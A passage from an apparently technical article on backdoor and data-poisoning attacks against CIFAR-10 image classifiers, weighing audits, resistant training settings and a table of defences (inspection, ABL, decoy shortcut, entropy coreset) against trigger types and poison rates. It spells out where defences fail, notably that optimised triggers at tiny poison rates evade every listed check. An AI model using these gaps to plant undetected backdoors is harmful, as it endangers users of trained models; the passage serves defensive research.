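Seddik and Seddik warn that audits based on linear models can systematically underestimate the risk of a backdoor. The measurement in Mithridates doesn't have this problem, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov train the real network. The problem does arise if a defender measures a trigger at one poison rate and uses the linear formula to predict how strong it must be at a much lower rate, because the formula overestimates the strength an attacker needs. If the defender instead extrapolates from a strong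 test trigger to a weaker one, the formula underestimates how many more poisoned images the attacker needs, so the estimate is cautious.

More resistant settings also lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the settings in the table lowered it from 89.3% to 86.5%. Raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42. This is partly because poisoned images resemble a small, unusual group, and settings that stop a network from learning such groups also affect rare classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat photographs from CIFAR-10, the resistant settings lowered accuracy on the remaining cats.

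### Which check covers which attack

The next table compares the checks for attacks on CIFAR-10. Poison rates are shares of the whole dataset.

| Attack | Inspecting images | ABL | Decoy shortcut or entropy coreset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, wrong labels, 5–10% | Finds it quickly | Works | Both work |
| Faint overlay or SSBA, wrong labels, 5–10% | Finds the wrong labels | Works on SSBA, unreliable on the overlay | Coreset works on both, decoy works on the overlay |
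| Slowly learned warp (WaNet), wrong labels, 5–10% | Finds the wrong labels | Often fails | Both work, but the decoy depends on its size |
| Faint stripes, correct labels, about 5% | Rarely finds anything | Mostly works | Decoy works, coreset untested |
| Faint trigger, wrong labels, 1% | Usually finds wrong labels in 300 images | Less reliable as the loss gap shrinks | Both mostly work |
| Optimised trigger, 0.01% | Requires checking about half the dataset | At most 5 of the 500 suspects are poisoned | Untested |

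Inspection and the learning-based defences complement each other most clearly on WaNet, where the trigger can defeat ABL but the wrong labels are easy to see. If an attack keeps the correct labels, inspectors have no wrong labels to find. But unless the attacker optimises the trigger, the attack then needs many poisoned images, which gives the newer defences more poisoned examples to use.

No check in the table is reliable against an optimised trigger with very few poisoned images. Resistant training settings help, but they raised the number of poisoned images the optimised pattern needed only from 9 to 33. Neither of the 2026 defences has results for fewer than 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. An entropy coreset might not exclude such images. If it kept 55% of the dataset and was no better than chance at removing the five poisoned images, two or three of them would remain.
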